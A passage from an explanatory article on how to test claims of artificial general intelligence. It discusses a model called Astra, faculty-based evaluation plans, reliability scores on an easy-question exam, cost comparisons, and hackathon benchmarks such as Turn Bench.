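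The risk of the opposite mistake, passing a system that lacks a required ability, doesn't grow as tests are added. A system with one real gap has to pass the test of that ability by luck, so requiring ten passes keeps the chance of a false pass at 5% or less. An evaluation that requires all ten therefore helps prevent false claims of AGI, but it often rejects a system that qualifies. Its designers have to decide which mistake would be worse.

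### Reliability, lasting learning and cost

A percentile based on average scores can hide how often a system fails at tasks it can usually do. Burnell and colleagues treat variation between attempts as noise that makes ability harder to estimate, but for a user it is also a fault in the product. The exam of easy questions, which Burnell and two of the same colleagues worked on, measures this variation directly.

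*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on tasks such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single attempt, and 100% on a lenient measure that credits a success in any of four attempts. They averaged 85.8% on a strict measure, which requires a model to get every prompt in a family right across repeated attempts. Among a dozen models from three companies, strict scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%, although all scored at least 98.5% on the lenient measure.

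So even the worst of that dozen could answer a question from almost every family, but it could do so dependably in fewer than one in five. For the best models, the strict score is about what scattered mistakes would produce, since four independent attempts, each with a 97% chance of passing, would all succeed 89% of the time. These models seem to have all the abilities the exam tests, at least at this level of difficulty, but they use them unreliably.

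Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Kelly and colleagues chose questions partly for how surprising a failure would be, so the scores aren't an estimate of how often models fail at everyday tasks.

The plan includes lasting learning in its list of faculties but doesn't specify how long the learning should last. Burnell and colleagues say that a robust system should learn new things and retain them. They distinguish failing to learn, where a system never updates an old fact, from failing to remember, where it updates the fact but later loses the update. To tell these apart, a tester would have to check both the system and the human comparison group soon after teaching them something and again some days later.

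The ten faculties don't include the ability to carry a piece of work through several days. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long tasks, but they insist that tests of separate faculties can't replace trials of complete jobs. METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's office tasks partly cover such jobs. Creativity isn't a separate faculty either, because judging whether a new idea is good is so subjective. The plan does include some of its components, such as switching between ways of thinking and coming up with hypotheses.

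Burnell and colleagues don't count speed as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware, but they want testers to record it for every task. A self-driving car that identifies a hazard correctly but too late is no use. Speed also depends on the harness. ARC Prize found that its runs of Astra were about 3.7 times faster when the harness preserved the model's reasoning.

The result of a cost comparison depends on how the human's cost is measured. Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost about 27 times as much per game as a human tester, which is the figure an employer needs. But most of the tester's fee pays for the person's time. ARC Prize calculated that electricity equal to the energy a brain uses during a game would cost 0.067 cents. By that measure Astra was about half a million times as expensive, a figure that someone interested in how efficiently brains and computers work might prefer.

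### An audit of the evidence on Astra

Nobody has run the whole evaluation plan on Astra, but a week after its release the AGI Society, which runs the main conference on AGI, compared the public evidence with older proposals for testing AGI. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) acknowledges that no test for AGI is generally accepted. The table shows seven of the proposals it lists, with the evidence on Astra as of early December.

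| Proposal | What the system must do | Evidence on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games | ARC Prize's results, 62.7% or 99.9% |
| Benchmarks of work by agents | Complete jobs on a computer | OpenAI's own results |
| METR's time horizon | Finish long tasks, mostly in software | About a working week, reported in November |
| Turing's imitation game | Converse like a person | Results from earlier GPT models |
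| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers can't account for | Results from earlier GPT models |
| Wozniak's coffee test | Make coffee in an unfamiliar home | None |
| Robot student test | Take a university degree as students do | None |

OpenAI's launch tests cover reasoning, browsing, programming, security, science and professional work, all done on a computer, so they don't show whether the model could pass the coffee test. That gap matters only to someone who thinks AGI has to include physical work.

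Results from earlier models are useful, but they can't safely replace testing Astra itself. Astra can surely hold a conversation at least as well as GPT-4.5 could, but passing as human is a more specific skill, and a company may have trained its newer model to be more open about being an AI. A new imitation game with Astra would be cheap to run, so there is little reason to infer the result from earlier models.

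The AGI Society is equally careful about evidence from more powerful models. Within days of the claims about Astra, OpenAI announced a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then helped convert it into a form a computer could check. By November, Kelly and colleagues were citing the work as formally verified progress on the problem.

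The internal model therefore gets credit for the discovery. If a company could combine the best results of all its models, it could describe a general system that nobody had built. Astra still gets credit for converting the proof into a form that a computer can check. This is one of the ten tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet, and this was a hard example, but the bet requires the AI to do it for proofs in general.

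The same rule applies to Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in the harness that preserves reasoning. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it also got the highest strict score on that exam, 92.4%. These results support claims about the best AI of late 2026, but they can't settle whether Brockman was right about the model he released in September.

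The evidence on Astra covers the ten faculties very unevenly. There is a lot on problem solving and controlling a computer, and some on perception, but the published scores contain little on attention, social cognition or metacognition. ARC-AGI-3 also tests learning and planning over a short period and has a human comparison, but no representative sample of adults has taken the other tests. With these gaps, nobody can yet draw even a rough profile of Astra.

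### Building the missing tests

In March, Burnell and colleagues found good benchmarks for problem solving, perception and knowledge of the world, but large gaps elsewhere. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a competition to fill five of these gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The competition ran on Kaggle, a site for data science contests, offered $200,000 in prizes and gave entrants a month.

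*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, a blog post by zxsimon, one of the hackathon's winners, shows how hard it is to isolate a faculty. zxsimon started with metacognition and doubted that a model's stated confidence means much. An alternative is to let the model bet, for example by giving it one point for a right answer, taking away four for a wrong one and giving it nothing for declining to answer. To maximise its score, the model should answer only if it is more than 80% sure, because at 80% the expected gain of 0.8 points equals the expected loss. Varying the penalty reveals how sure the model is, provided that it plays rationally and is not especially averse to losses.

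The winning entry, Turn Bench, tests executive functions with two kinds of simple game. In one, the player either gathers resources by hand or spends several turns building a farm to produce them, and the goal changes partway through. Claude Haiku put five days into a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, then added "I must finish what I started" and kept building. In the other, the player has to discover which creatures beat which. Qwen3-30B found a good match on its third turn, but spent about ten more turns confirming that its other creatures were worse. By then the rules had reversed, and it didn't look for a new match.

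These failures look like poor executive control, and they are much easier to interpret than a failed office workflow. But the comparison group was only five people, all of whom found the creature games trivial. Even if a third of adults had trouble with the games, a sample of five would include none of them about 13% of the time. The full test has 800 games, but they are variations on two designs, and anyone can play them online, so they aren't held out. zxsimon admits not knowing whether the results reflect the models' best performance, or whether success at the games predicts success at real work.

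Turn Bench is a useful prototype. To become the kind of test that Burnell and colleagues describe, it would need private games in several more designs and a representative sample of a few hundred adults. Testing that many people would probably cost far more than the prize.

Google DeepMind's exam of easy questions is further along in some respects. Rojas reports that its developers kept 432 of the 544 prompts private and that models take it without internet access. The company has invited the public to find more everyday questions that leading models get wrong. These additions will keep the exam difficult, but each new version will contain more questions that people chose because models had failed them.

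### Can any finite set of tests be enough?

Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only part of human intelligence, and he thinks the word "general" probably means that there will never be a single test for AGI. However many tests a system passes, there will always be an untried task that it might fail.

Every general claim based on evidence extends beyond the cases examined, including claims about human ability, since nobody has tested any person on every possible task. A polling firm can estimate the views of millions of voters by asking about a thousand of them, because a random sample can support a conclusion about everyone it represents. Likewise, 385 tasks can support a conclusion about millions if the testers draw them at random from those millions.

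It is hard to say what the tasks represent. There is no list of everything a mind can do from which to sample tasks, as a polling firm can sample from a list of voters. The ten faculties are categories, and whoever writes the tasks for each faculty decides what to include. People's scores are also easier to generalise from because people resemble one another. A driving examiner who watches someone for 40 minutes can rely on long experience of how such drivers behave later, but no one has comparable experience with a new kind of AI.

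An evaluation could generate its tasks by a fixed procedure, so that the pool is well defined and never runs out. The AGI Society lists a proposal by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe for a test that creates interactive environments this way and adapts to the speed and level of whatever is taking it. But the procedure also gives developers a definite target. Faisal reports that the winning team in ARC Prize's 2026 contest scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3 with a program that runs offline, and nobody has suggested that this program is AGI. Doing well on one family of tasks, however large, is weak evidence of doing well on others.

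Another response is to pay people to look for failures, as Google DeepMind is doing. If thousands of skilled people searched for months and found no ordinary task that a system consistently failed, that would be better evidence of generality than passing any fixed exam. But a search like this doesn't produce a failure rate, and its result depends on how hard people look.

Combining a sample of tasks with an open search would answer much of Walsh's objection, since the sample measures how often the system fails and the search can uncover gaps the designers didn't think of. The conclusion would still have to name the tasks, the people and the tools involved. A finite number of tests can support a claim such as "This system outperforms 60% of adults with secondary education on these ten sets of tasks, with web search switched off."
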